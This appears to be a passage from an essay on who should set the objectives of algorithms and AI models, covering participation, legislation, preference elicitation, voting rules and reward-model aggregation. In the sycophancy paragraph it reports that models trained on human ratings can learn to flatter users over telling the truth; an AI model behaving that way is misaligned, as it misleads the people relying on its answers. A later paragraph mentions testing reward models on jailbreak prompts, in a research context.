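Legislation is slow as well. The EU adopted its Platform Work Directive in 2024 and gave member states until December 2026 to write it into national law. Laws also have to be general. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought lawmakers don't know what situations will arise and haven't fully worked out what they want in them. Whoever applies a law has to fill in the rest. In court, a judge does this, constrained by earlier decisions and giving reasons that later judges can use. Caputo thinks AI models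 now do much the same when they interpret instructions. If he is right, a legislature that sets only broad limits leaves many decisions to the company that trained the model.

Ovadya and colleagues add that developers know more about their systems than governments do, can act faster, and operate across borders. They also note that some governments are not very democratic. These are good reasons not to rely on legislatures alone, but they don't show that a panel would do better than a company's own staff.

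Another 2019 experiment led by Lee, cited by Wielinga and Buijsman, suggests that a direct say has a value that legislation can't easily supply. Groups used an algorithm to divide goods among their members. Letting them discuss and change the result made the algorithm seem fairer, whereas explaining how it worked did not. Yet 80% of the groups changed nothing. The participants may have valued being heard, or they may have found that they couldn't improve on the result.

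Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reject eight common arguments against democratising AI as misconceptions, but allow that the project may have drawbacks. One worry is that the public decides badly. In *How to really democratize AI*, Zimmermann grants that democracies can be slow, fickle and misinformed, but says that control by corporate boards is worse. She does not directly compare the two, and her remedy, better-informed citizens with help from journalists and activists, would take years.

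Participants may also want things that nobody should give them. A drivers' panel might vote to send the worst jobs to recent immigrants. Lee and colleagues worry about people with views that are "not socially acceptable", and suggest keeping participation within the bounds of public reason, a term from political philosophy for principles that everyone could be expected to accept. They leave it to future work to decide where those bounds lie. Discrimination law already marks out some of them. This seems to me the best argument for legislatures: 

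they can protect people whom a panel's majority would be happy to outvote.

### The cost in time

Participation takes time, and Himmelreich argues that this creates its own injustices, because the people with the most at stake often have the least time, money and freedom to organise. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that even volunteering at the food charity required a car and some free time.

The burden also grows with the number of systems. A courier might be subject to a platform's dispatch program, a bank's credit model, a landlord's screening tool and a benefits office's fraud detector. Spending two hours a month on each would take her a full working day, and the people who kept turning up would tend to be those with spare time or a strong grievance. Drawing on the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus, Wielinga and Buijsman add that participants may do work that mainly helps the system's owner sell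 a better product.

Paying people deals with part of this. German works councillors, for example, do their council work in paid hours. People also don't all have to take part in everything. Ovadya and colleagues favour sortition, choosing participants at random as courts choose juries. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest focusing participation on how a system is governed, since helping to design one takes more work and gives people less control. They admit that some people, such as benefit claimants who are too ill to work, will need others to represent them.

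*The urban right to AI* compares participation to the consultations that cities already pay for when they build physical infrastructure. It proposes spending more on participation when systems are riskier, and weighing that expense against the cost of repairing a harmful system. This is reasonable for a platform with thousands of drivers, but a café that uses an app to schedule six staff would do better to talk to the staff directly.

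### The owner's right to decide

Employers also claim the right to run their own business. American union contracts commonly include a management-rights clause, which lets management decide matters such as how to direct staff and what equipment to use. In *First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that a firm need not bargain over whether to close part of its business for purely economic reasons. The Court said Congress had not expected a union to become "an equal partner in the running of the business enterprise". When screenwriters asked for limits on AI in 2023, the studios at first rejected them and offered annual meetings about technology instead, according to the writers' union.

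AI developers seldom appeal to property so openly, but they reserve the final decision, as Anthropic does on safety and OpenAI does on changes to its Model Spec. *AI Narrative Breakdown* quotes an early OpenAI message saying that everyone should benefit from AI but that "it's totally OK to not share the science". The message was about publishing research, but it separates sharing the benefits from sharing the work, much as a management-rights clause does.

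The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of this view in 1970, arguing that a company's managers should serve its owners within the rules of society. Owners put up the money and lose it if the business fails, and workers or customers who dislike its aims can go elsewhere. Ovadya and colleagues reply that profit is a good guide to social benefit only if a company bears the costs it imposes on others, which usually requires government action. Leaving is also hard when an AI system is part of the devices and services people depend on, and a job applicant can't choose which screening software an employer uses.

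Property rights have never let owners do whatever they like. A factory owner, for example, can't lock the fire exits. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that private power over people's careers, finances and health care needs justification just as state power does, though not necessarily by the same methods. The right method depends on the kind of power and on how burdensome the process would be. Ownership is therefore a reason to let the operator decide by default, but that default weakens as the system affects more people who can't avoid it.

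### Where the disagreement lies

The three positions are closer in principle than they first appear. Few advocates of participation want a public vote on model architecture, and Himmelreich doesn't want companies to escape the law. Much of the dispute is about what would happen in practice, and it comes down to four questions:

- **Can anyone capture people's priorities reliably enough to act on them?** If answers change with the wording or from one day to the next, the case for expert judgement improves.
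- **Is there a way to combine conflicting priorities that the losers have reason to accept?** If not, Himmelreich's case for leaving the large conflicts to elected institutions is stronger.
- **What does an operator do when people's priorities would cost it money or control?** If operators usually go along with them, surveys may be enough. If they don't, people need binding rights or legislation.
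- **Do the answers change for a general-purpose AI model?** Its developer can't list everyone it will affect or everything they will use it for, and no single workforce or legislature represents them all.

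## Can people's priorities be captured reliably?

People's answers are a sound basis for an objective if they would be much the same next week, cover what matters to the people asked, and reflect those people's own priorities rather than how someone asked the question. An answer can meet one of these conditions but not another.

### A driver and an unsafe pick-up

Suppose one of the courier company's drivers values a job at its pay, minus $1 for each mile, and minus another $8 if she feels unsafe at the pick-up. The company wants to learn her priorities from the jobs she picks, but it records only pay and miles. She is offered a 2-mile job that pays $12 and has a safe pick-up, and a 5-mile job that pays $18 and has an unsafe one. She takes the safe job because it is worth $10 to her and the other is worth $5.

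In the company's records, she chose $12 for 2 miles over $18 for 5 miles, giving up $6 to avoid 3 miles. If only pay and miles mattered, avoiding a mile would have to be worth more than $2 to her. Suppose the program sets the value at $2.50 a mile.

| Job | Pick-up | Worth to her | Program's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12, 2 miles | Safe | 10 | 7 |
| $18, 5 miles | Unsafe | 5 | 5.5 |
| $18, 5 miles | Safe | 13 | 5.5 |

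When a safe job at $18 and 5 miles comes up, the program scores it below the $12 job and turns it down for her, although she would have preferred it.

More data will help if unsafe pick-ups are as common nearby as far away, because her later choices will then pull the estimate back towards $1. If most unsafe pick-ups are in a distant part of town, her later choices will lead to the same mistake.

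Asking her about imaginary jobs described only by pay and miles produces the opposite error. She can't account for safety because the question doesn't mention it. The program correctly learns that a mile costs her $1, but then sends her to the unsafe $18 job because it scores 13. In both versions, she could give the same answers every day for a year, so checking them for consistency would never reveal the missing feature.

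### What the form leaves out

Min Kyung Lee, who led the food charity study, later adapted its method for work-scheduling software. For *Participatory Algorithmic Management* (2021), Lee, Nigam and colleagues first interviewed nine shift workers and two managers. Then 25 shift workers built models of their own schedule preferences and of how a manager should assign shifts fairly. Each worker chose from a list the features that mattered, said how important each one was, and compared pairs of options. The program then showed workers the weights they had stated, the weights it had inferred from their comparisons, and an example ranking to check.

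For individual tasks, the researchers used a quicker method. Workers answered nine questions about how each task affected their well-being, including stress, physical risk and autonomy, and then ranked the tasks. Lee and colleagues recommend ranking for people who already know their preferences, and comparisons for people who are still working them out.

The workers' preferences about their own schedules varied a lot, while their ideas of fairness were more alike. An employer could therefore learn something about fairness from a small group, but it would have to ask each worker about their schedule preferences.

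Choosing features from a list only helps if the right ones are on it. The schedule features cover the type of shift, total hours, weekends, and whether the pattern of days stays the same from week to week. None covers how much notice a worker gets, although the paper describes employers commonly extending, cancelling or adding shifts less than 24 hours ahead. A worker who would accept fewer hours in return for two weeks' notice could not express that preference in this model.

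People may also care about what others receive. Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe (2024), in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, argue that asking people only what they want for themselves misses their preferences about the objective itself. They borrow a formula from behavioural economics. For two drivers, it is

satisfaction = own earnings − α × (how far the other driver is ahead) − β × (how far the other driver is behind).

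Suppose α, the weight on earning less than the other person, is 0.4 for both Ana and Ben, and β, the weight on earning more, is 0.2. The company can divide the day's jobs so that Ana earns $160 and Ben $100, or so that they earn $120 each. If it asks only about earnings and adds them up, the unequal split has the higher total, $260 compared with $240. If it also counts their dislike of inequality, the unequal split is worth 148 to Ana and 76 to Ben, or 224 in total, which is less than the equal split's 240.

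Shirali and colleagues prove that taking a mild dislike of inequality into account causes only a small loss on the old measure, which ignores inequality. The relative loss grows at most in proportion to the strength of that dislike, however many people take part, and the gain on the new measure, which includes the dislike, can be far larger. One person can still lose heavily, and the worst such loss grows with the size of the group. Because the proofs concern hypothetical people who follow the formula, they show what a narrow questionnaire could miss, but not how much real drivers care about each other's pay.

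Sometimes the option people most want is missing. Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, studied school choice in San Francisco, where families could rank any of the district's 72 elementary schools. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council wanted good programmes in neighbourhoods with few resources, with places protected for local children. No ranking of the existing schools could express that. Some families also had no car or school bus, so they ranked schools by whether they could get there. The district could easily mistake such a ranking for a judgement about which schools were best.

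### Whether people give the same answer twice

The most detailed evidence on stability comes from questions about kidney transplants. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked members of the public which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 of these questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The same six questions appeared in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order. In the larger of the study's two versions, 52 people gave enough answers to analyze.

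On three easy questions, where nearly everyone agreed, people departed from their own usual answer at most 1% of the time. On three questions that divided the group, they did so 12% to 14% of the time. Someone answering by coin toss would do so about 40% of the time over 20 repeats. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to all six questions.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain why people answered the same question differently. The program asked them to confirm every choice, and on the repeated questions they went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer when they departed from their usual answer, averaging 13.7 seconds on one question, compared with 9.1 when they gave the usual one. Their answers varied most when a model, using weights inferred from all their answers, scored the two patients nearly equally.

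Unfortunately, close calls are also the most informative questions. If the driver is offered two safe jobs, one at $12 for 2 miles and the other at $18 for 3 miles, she will always take the second, which shows only that a mile costs her less than $6. A choice between $12 for 2 miles and $18 for 7 miles is nearly even for her, because the jobs are worth $10 and $11 after subtracting the $1 that each mile costs her. If she takes the second job, the program can infer that a mile costs her less than $1.20, which is close to the true figure. But on another day she might take the first, and the program would wrongly infer that a mile costs her more than $1.20.

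Some programs use a person's earlier answers to choose the next question, to learn more from fewer questions. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) finds that how well this works depends on what the program assumes about the form of people's preferences, and advises first checking how much their answers are likely to vary.

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' choices across every possible pair of patients. People's priorities seem only slightly more consistent across their own sessions than between different people. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed about 80% of the time, and models of two different people agreed about 73% of the time.

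But the method exaggerates this. When the researchers simulated participants who followed fixed rules perfectly, models from different sessions agreed only 89% of the time, because 60 answers are too few to identify someone's rules exactly. Also, the models used to compare different people were trained on all of each person's sessions, while those used to compare a person with themselves were each trained on only one. With equal amounts of data, the gap between the two comparisons would probably be wider.

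Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with more people and eight features per patient. Of 1,410 participants, they analysed the 404 who passed the attention checks in at least three sessions. On average, these participants changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question, and did so more often when a choice involved more trade-offs. Those who dropped out may have been less consistent.

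The averages hide large differences between people. The researchers found 147 participants who were relatively steady both in their answers and in the weights that a model inferred from them, and 153 who were unsteady in both. Models trained on one person's answers were wrong 16 percentage points more often for the unsteady group. In three of four tests, the errors for that group also grew with the number of questions since training. A courier company that gave all its drivers the same questionnaire could therefore represent some of them well and others badly, and the overall accuracy figure would not show which.

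Steadier participants tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired and taken a shortcut. A developer should favor their later answers if they had worked it out, and their earlier ones if they were tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which explanation is right from people's choices alone and also need their reasons.

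These participants were neither doctors nor patients, and their answers had no consequences. A driver who knows the work and has to live with the outcome might answer more consistently. Inconsistent answers also do her little harm if she values two jobs almost equally. Inconsistency matters more when people decide for others, as the food charity's participants did, because a volunteer may hardly care which of two pantries gets a delivery even though the choice matters to the pantries. Boerstler and colleagues think one survey is enough where preferences are clear or where 80% to 90% stability is acceptable, but not for deciding who gets a kidney.

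### How the question affects the answer

At the food charity, Lee and colleagues found that comparing pairs of organisations seemed to bring out people's practical priorities, and writing rules their ideals. One employee thought about day-to-day problems such as travel time when she compared pairs, but favoured poorer neighbourhoods when she wrote rules. She liked her written rules as a way of pushing herself beyond operational thinking, but she chose the model trained on her comparisons because travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice.

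Many participants said they found the comparisons emotional because they pictured real organisations. One volunteer found writing rules "robotic", and a pantry worker found it easier because it took the emotion out. Lee and colleagues suggest that writing general rules makes people think more abstractly. But everyone compared pairs before writing rules, so some people may simply have changed their minds between sessions.

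It is hard to say which method found the employee's real priorities. She might sincerely want the charity to help poorer areas more and also believe it can't do so with the volunteers it has. A designer who used only one method would have missed one of these views.

In his early comparisons, the volunteer who found rule-writing "robotic" had sometimes favoured larger organisations and sometimes smaller ones. Writing a rule made him decide that size shouldn't matter, and he then used new comparisons to test whether he could stick to that. The shift workers in the scheduling study also said that building their models helped them discover their preferences. This was useful to them, but it means some of those preferences formed during the exercise, and different questions might have led to different ones.

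Other people also influence preferences. The San Francisco parents found researching schools slow and frustrating, so they asked other parents. White, well-off parents told Robertson and Salehi that their peers strongly preferred a few schools reputed to be the best, and earlier research had found that such schools often have more white, well-off pupils. Many parents struggled to write a list, then firmly defended it as the best reflection of their child's interests. A preference picked up from friends can be sincere, but the district's algorithm treated it as a measure of each school's value to that family.

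People may also give answers they don't believe. A driver who wants short trips could exaggerate how much she dislikes distance. *Beyond Predictions* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) proposes a general method for weighing different people's interests in automated decisions, but it assumes that everyone's stated preferences are genuine and leaves strategic answers to future work.

### The same problems in AI training

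People who rate chatbot answers do much the same task as the kidney participants. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that their raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. That figure doesn't separate real disagreement between raters from raters changing their own minds. But random changes of mind should matter less here than at the food charity, because a reward model learns from many thousands of ratings by many people, and the changes tend to cancel out. Each of the charity's models learned from only one person's answers.

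The missing-feature problem takes a different form in reward models, which receive the full text of each answer, so no one has to decide in advance which few features to record. But the ratings can miss what raters can't see, such as whether a confident medical claim is true. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023) found that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that flatters their existing opinion to a correct one. A model trained on such ratings can learn to flatter, much as the courier company's program learned to treat miles as expensive. The driver knew that the pick-up was unsafe and could have told someone, but a rater can't report an error they don't notice.

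Raters also have the problem that Robertson and Salehi describe, since they choose between answers that the developer's models wrote and may want neither. Their ratings only partly reflect their own priorities because they follow the developer's guidelines.

Voting on statements captures people's priorities more completely. Participants in Anthropic's experiment could propose their own principles, and the same method would have let the driver propose one about unsafe pick-ups. But abstract statements probably encourage people to express ideals, as writing rules did at the charity. The "least scary" principle, which led the public's model to refuse a request for a scary story, may be an example. If its supporters had compared two stories for someone who had asked to be frightened, many would probably have chosen the scarier one.

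Anthropic's participants voted only once, so nobody knows how many would have voted differently a week later. The kidney studies suggest that the number would vary by statement. Support for "The AI should be kind" is probably as stable as the answers to the easy kidney questions, but opinions on individual liberty and the common good may well be less stable. OpenAI's grant teams also found that people's opinions about AI could change from day to day. A public constitution could therefore be fairly stable overall but unreliable on disputed questions, where the public's guidance would add most to what a developer already knows.

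Exaggeration is probably less of a worry when people vote on a chatbot's principles than when workers help design a workplace algorithm. A driver might earn more by misreporting her priorities, but one voter among a thousand has little to gain.

### Asking again, adding features and talking it over

Supporters of participation can reply that these are faults of quick surveys, and that better methods would correct many of them. The simplest is to ask people more than once. In the food charity's second round of comparisons, participants could apply what they had decided while writing rules. Designers can also see from repeated rounds which answers are unstable.

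The designer still has to decide how to handle changes in people's answers. If people are learning, recent answers should count for more, and Keswani and colleagues cite a method that does this. If people are only inconsistent, the designer should use a method that tolerates random errors. Using the wrong method could mean ignoring a considered change of mind or mistaking one bad day's answers for a lasting change in priorities.

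Another remedy is to let people add features. The driver would add one for unsafe pick-ups, and the scheduling study's workers could add one for notice. Each new feature needs data, though, and no database records where a driver feels unsafe, so drivers would have to report it themselves. Each new feature also requires asking people more questions, and even 60 answers were not enough to fully identify a perfectly consistent set of rules about five features.

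An easier check is to show people what their model would do. If the driver saw that the program would turn down the safe job at $18, she would object, and the company could ask why. The food charity's third session and the last step of the scheduling study both worked this way.

Discussion can help when one person overlooks a feature that another remembers. Delgado and colleagues explain that deliberation theory, the study of how people reason together about public decisions, developed partly in response to methods that simply add up preferences. Ranking a fixed set of options assumes that what people want is among them, and it doesn't allow for people changing their minds as they learn. In deliberation, a small group hears from experts, discusses the trade-offs and then reconsiders.

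Robertson and Salehi recommend discussion too, along with letting families weigh features of schools, such as distance or language programmes, and comment on the algorithm's priority rules. As an example of the information people would need, they describe how a doctoral student, Matt Kasman, used simulations in 2014 to show San Francisco's officials that a proposal to give local children higher priority would hold back progress towards equal access. The officials rejected the proposal, but families had no such tool. A courier company could similarly show its drivers how a month's work would have changed if the algorithm had used different weights.

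A large test of deliberation, though not about AI, took place in Dallas in 2019. James Fishkin and colleagues describe it in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021). A sample of 523 American voters spent a long weekend discussing national policy in small groups, with briefing papers and experts to question, while a control group of 844 stayed at home. Democrats and Republicans who attended moved closer together on most of the proposals where they had been furthest apart. Deliberation can clearly change people's answers, but the new answers aren't necessarily better, because the briefing papers and the most confident speakers also influence them.

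A weekend in Dallas also costs far more than an online survey. Delgado and colleagues found that researchers short of time and money often used human or algorithmic stand-ins for the people affected. Other researchers have begun to generate the answers with language models. A simulated driver's answers might be perfectly consistent, but they can't reveal an unsafe pick-up that nobody put in the data.

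### What would settle the question

An experiment could test most of this at once. A platform would randomly assign drivers to express their priorities through comparisons, written rules or group discussion, and let all of them add features. It would then build a model from each driver's answers. Three months later, each driver would judge real jobs picked by her own model, another driver's model or a formula that an engineer wrote alone, without knowing which had picked each job.

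If drivers usually preferred their own model's choices, and the method they had used made little difference, that would answer critics who say people's priorities are too unstable to use. If another driver's model did just as well, there would be little point in modelling individuals, though a group might still write a good shared formula. If the engineer's formula did best, the case for expert design would be much stronger.

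An AI developer could run a similar test on written principles. It would divide a random sample of the public into groups and have two groups write constitutions by each method. It would then train a model on each constitution and, months later, ask people from the same population to compare how the models handle difficult requests. If groups using the same method produced similar models, but different methods produced very different ones, the developer's choice of method would determine much of what "the public" appeared to want.

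## How are conflicting priorities combined, and who gets how many votes?

Even people who know what they want can disagree, so someone has to choose an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one decision. The food charity's program used the Borda rule, which gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it, and gave each group a fixed share of the vote. Both choices affect who gets the food.

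### One donation under different rules

Suppose a donation could go to organisation A, B or C. The charity's staff rank them A, B, C, while the recipients, volunteers and donors all rank them B, A, C. The groups have the vote shares that the real participants proposed: 46% for staff, 24% for recipients, 19% for volunteers and 11% for donors. With two points for a first place and one for a second, A gets 46 × 2 + 54 × 1 = 146 points and B gets 46 × 1 + 54 × 2 = 154, so B wins.

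Suppose the staff expect this result and pretend to like B least. B loses the 46 points they were giving it, and A wins. If every group had a quarter of the vote, this tactic would fail.

| Shares | Staff's ranking | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46, 24, 19, 11 | Honest (A, B, C) | 146 | 154 | 0 | B |
| 46, 24, 19, 11 | False (A, C, B) | 146 | 108 | 46 | A |
| 25 each | Honest (A, B, C) | 125 | 175 | 0 | B |
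| 25 each | False (A, C, B) | 125 | 150 | 25 | B |

In a direct vote between A and B, B would win 54 to 46. The staff would already be voting for A, so they could gain nothing by lying.

If everyone ranks the options honestly, the staff need more than half the vote to get A chosen. If the staff rank B last, more than a third is enough. Ranking a rival last takes more points from it when the list is longer, so with twelve options more than a twelfth would be enough, as long as everyone else still ranked A just below B.

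The vote shares and the rule for combining votes are therefore part of the objective, just as the weights on distance and poverty are. Whoever controls the shares or the rule can change where the food goes without changing any participant's model.

Participants at the charity proposed each group's share of the vote, but the researchers chose the Borda rule to combine the votes. Lee and colleagues explained the rule in neutral terms, avoiding words such as "democratic", and several participants liked that every organisation got a score. But three had trouble thinking of an alternative, and a shelter director said he was fine with the rule because he didn't know what else there could be. The rule also tends to favour compromises. The program's top twelve organisations often included no group's first choice, and seven participants asked to see those first choices as well.

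### Why no rule is neutral

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can meet a short list of reasonable demands. In its standard form, his theorem covers any case with at least three options and a finite number of voters, at least two, who may rank the options in any order. The rule must always produce a complete and consistent group ranking, so if A is above B and B is above C, A must also be above C. No rule can do this and also meet all three of these conditions:

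- If every voter ranks one option above another, the group ranking does too.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how voters order those two, not on where they place a third.
- No single voter's ranking always decides the result.

The Borda rule fails the second condition. When the staff moved C above B, no voter changed how they ranked A against B, yet A overtook B.

Majority votes between pairs of options meet the second condition, but they can produce an inconsistent ranking. Suppose the staff rank three organisations A, B, C, the recipients and donors rank them B, C, A, and the volunteers rank them C, A, B. With the charity's vote shares, A beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 81 to 19, and C beats A by 54 to 46. A majority would therefore prefer a different organisation whichever one gets the food.

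The philosopher Allan Gibbard (1973) and the economist Mark Satterthwaite (1975) separately proved a related result about lying. It covers rules that pick one winner from people's rankings without using chance, where at least three options can win and voters may hold any ranking. Under every such rule, either the same voter's favourite always wins, or a voter can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking.

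Voting can still be useful despite these theorems. With only two options, a majority vote meets all of Arrow's conditions and gives nobody a reason to lie. In some disputes with more options, the options lie along a scale, and people like an option less the further it is from their favorite. Suppose five drivers with such preferences are choosing c, the courier company's weight on waiting time, and they want 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. If the company takes the average, which is 0.3, the driver who wants 0.5 can raise the result to 0.5 by claiming to want 1.5. If it takes the middle value, the result is 0.3 for any claim she makes above 0.3.

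Bachmann and colleagues suggest using median-based methods to set numerical limits on AI systems, partly because these methods discourage this kind of exaggeration. They are harder to apply to a whole formula, because drivers trading off pay, distance and waiting time may have no obvious middle position.

### Could participants cheat at the charity?

Gibbard and Satterthwaite showed that voters can sometimes benefit from lying about their preferences, but not how often, or whether a real voter would notice the opportunity. Lee and colleagues think it "virtually impossible" for individuals at the charity to benefit this way, because nobody directly controls the final algorithm or can foresee the donations it will handle.

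Learned models do make cheating harder. In the example above, the staff pushed B to the bottom by name, but the charity's real models ranked organisations by their features. If B is both closer and needier than C, any model that gives points only for closeness and need will rank B above C. To reverse that order, the staff would have to answer the comparison questions as if being close or needy counted against an organisation, and their models would then misdirect many other donations too. They would also need to know how the other groups' models would vote.

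Lee and colleagues' argument is weaker for someone who wants the same thing from almost every donation, as the director of a large pantry might. The three staff members are best placed to exploit this, because each has about 15 votes in 100, they work together, and they know the service well. A staff member who cares somewhat more about short drives than other people could answer as though only short drives mattered.

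Lee and colleagues also want to explore an open version in which people could join or change their answers at any time. Participants could then watch where donations went and adjust their answers until they liked the results, which is much easier than predicting the results in advance. Fixed group shares would at least stop people from gaining votes for their group by recruiting friends. If eight more people from recipient organisations joined, the group would still have 24 votes, and each member would have 1.5 instead of 3. Lee and colleagues accept that only real use can test their claim.

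### Chatbot ratings as votes

AI developers combine preferences too, though they seldom call it voting. A reward model, for example, learns from comparisons pooled across many raters. The usual method assumes that each answer has one true quality, which raters judge with some error. If raters want different things, the method determines whose preferences prevail.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this method ranks answers as the Borda rule would. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that a rater prefers x to y with probability

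1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))).

The computer then looks for the scores that best fit the raters' choices. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the answers that win most often get the highest scores. At the best fit, the average win rate the model expects for each answer against its rivals equals its actual win rate, and a higher score always means a higher expected rate. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen answers, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

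Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant lowers satisfaction by 1 unit for 80% of users and raises it by 10 units for the other 20%. On average, users gain 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. But answers that mention the grant lose 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

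The reward model isn't given the raters' incomes, so the developer may not notice that some raters have been outvoted. If raters disagreed only because of random error that affected all answers alike, the method would rank the answers by their average value. It goes wrong when groups differ systematically. It also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, as the Borda rule does in elections.

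A step that looks like data cleaning can change the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers replace the raters' votes on each pair of answers with the majority's choice before training. This amounts to the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. Under that rule, B would have won the charity's donation even after the staff ranked it last.

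Near-duplicate options can also change the result. This problem rarely arises at a charity, where the list of organisations exists before anyone votes, but in AI training a language model writes the options and often produces the same answer in several wordings. Suppose the charity's list gains a near-copy of A, and everyone ranks the copy just below A. With four options, a first place is worth three points, so A gets 46 × 3 + 54 × 2 = 246 points and B gets 46 × 1 + 54 × 3 = 208. A now wins, although everyone voted honestly and nobody changed their mind about A and B. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that are similar to others, but a designer then has to decide what counts as similar.

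Real reward models also have to score answers they have never seen, so they can't give each answer its own independent score. Luise Ge and colleagues proved that, as a result, a simple reward model can rank answer A below answer B even when every rater preferred A. The Borda rule never does this. The proof doesn't establish how common such cases are.

### What comparisons miss

The low-income students lost because a comparison gives little information about how strongly someone feels. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much this can lower average satisfaction. They assume that the more strongly people prefer an answer, the more reliably they choose it. The probability that they choose it is 1 / (1 + e^−βd), where d is the difference in value between the two answers and β sets how sharply people respond to that difference.

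Suppose 70% of users value answer X at 0.2 and answer Y at 0, while the other 30% value Y at 1 and X at 0. The average value is 0.14 for X and 0.30 for Y. If β is 5, the first group picks X about 73% of the time and the second picks Y about 99% of the time. X therefore wins 51% of comparisons, even though Y's average value is more than twice as high. The second group's preference is five times as strong, but X would still win a majority of comparisons if that group picked Y every time.

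A method's distortion is the best possible average satisfaction divided by the average it actually delivers, in the worst case. In this example the ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.14, or about 2.1. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(β ÷ 2) × (1 + e^−β) ÷ (1 − e^−β),

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. A cleverer algorithm cannot avoid this, because the comparisons don't contain the missing information.

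For large β, the standard method's distortion is at least about β, twice the minimum. It can grow exponentially with β when the trained model must stay close to the original one, as developers normally require. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback keeps distortion near the minimum with or without this requirement.

Nash learning searches for a mix of answers that no other mix beats in head-to-head comparisons. In the charity's three-way cycle, it would send donations to A 62% of the time, to C 30% and to B 8%. But it would not help the users who want Y, because X still wins more comparisons. These worst-case results don't measure how far a typical chatbot falls short.

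An average can also hide one group's losses. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines distortion separately for each group. A developer might also reject the average as a goal. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but a developer who multiplied the two halves' values instead would prefer the first answer, because its product is 4 and the second's is 3.

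A developer can't pursue that second goal with only one comparison from each person, because an indifferent public and one split evenly between strong opposing views would both produce a tie. Under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell these cases apart, but the developer would have to record which answers came from the same person.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tried a different remedy, a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Using a score near the bottom of that range gives people who object to an answer something close to a veto. The researchers trained the model on an Anthropic dataset in which raters had judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, but they left out which standard applied to each answer. They then tested it on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving a harmful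 answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25% of the time. With the low scores, one version of their model did so 13% of the time. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

### What consensus thresholds do to minorities

Projects that ask the public for written principles often protect minorities by requiring very broad agreement. Anthropic's public constitution kept statements whose agreement rates in two opinion groups, multiplied together, were at least 0.723. Konya and colleagues required more than 66% support in every segment of the public.

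Anthropic's method protects a minority only if the algorithm puts it in its own group. The larger of the two groups had 708 members. If 50 of them rejected a statement and everyone else agreed with it, the statement would score 658 ÷ 708 × 1 = 0.93 and pass easily. If the algorithm had put those 50 people in a third group, the statement would have scored zero. The number of groups also matters. With 90% agreement in each group, a statement passes with two groups, scoring 0.81, but fails with five, scoring 0.59.

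Konya and colleagues' rule gives small segments a lot of blocking power. In a sample of 300, a segment of 15 people could stop an objective if six of them did not support it. This is useful if the objective would harm them, but the same six people could block one that another minority badly needs.

These thresholds generally help a minority that wants to block something more than one that wants to add something. Suppose 15% of the courier company's drivers have to be home by three o'clock. If adding a term to the formula requires 75% support, they can add one for this need only if most of the other drivers back them. Majorities do sometimes support such requests. Anthropic's participants, for example, approved principles on access for disabled people. But if the drivers' proposal fails, the company's existing formula stays in place. Similarly, Anthropic's participants did not agree on the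 conflict between individual liberty and the common good, so the model's handling of it depended on the rest of its training, which the company controlled.

Bachmann and colleagues discuss proportionality as an alternative, in which a group making up 15% of the people affected should be able to influence at least 15% of decisions. The preferences of drivers who need to be home by three could then decide some of each day's jobs. For an AI constitution, the public could choose principles much as voters elect a committee, so that a minority gets some of the principles it wants.

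Proportionality works less well for a rule such as refusing to explain how to make a poison, because a chatbot can't sensibly follow that rule 85% of the time. Developers could also train separate reward models for different groups, or offer users several answers. But Halpern and colleagues warn that tailoring a model to each person may reinforce their existing beliefs.

### Votes by role, expertise or stake

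In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, to decide whose feedback to collect, what kind to ask for and how to combine it. When a developer pools raters' comparisons, each one counts as a vote, so a rater who judges 5,000 pairs has a hundred times the influence of one who judges 50, which would be hard to defend as fair.

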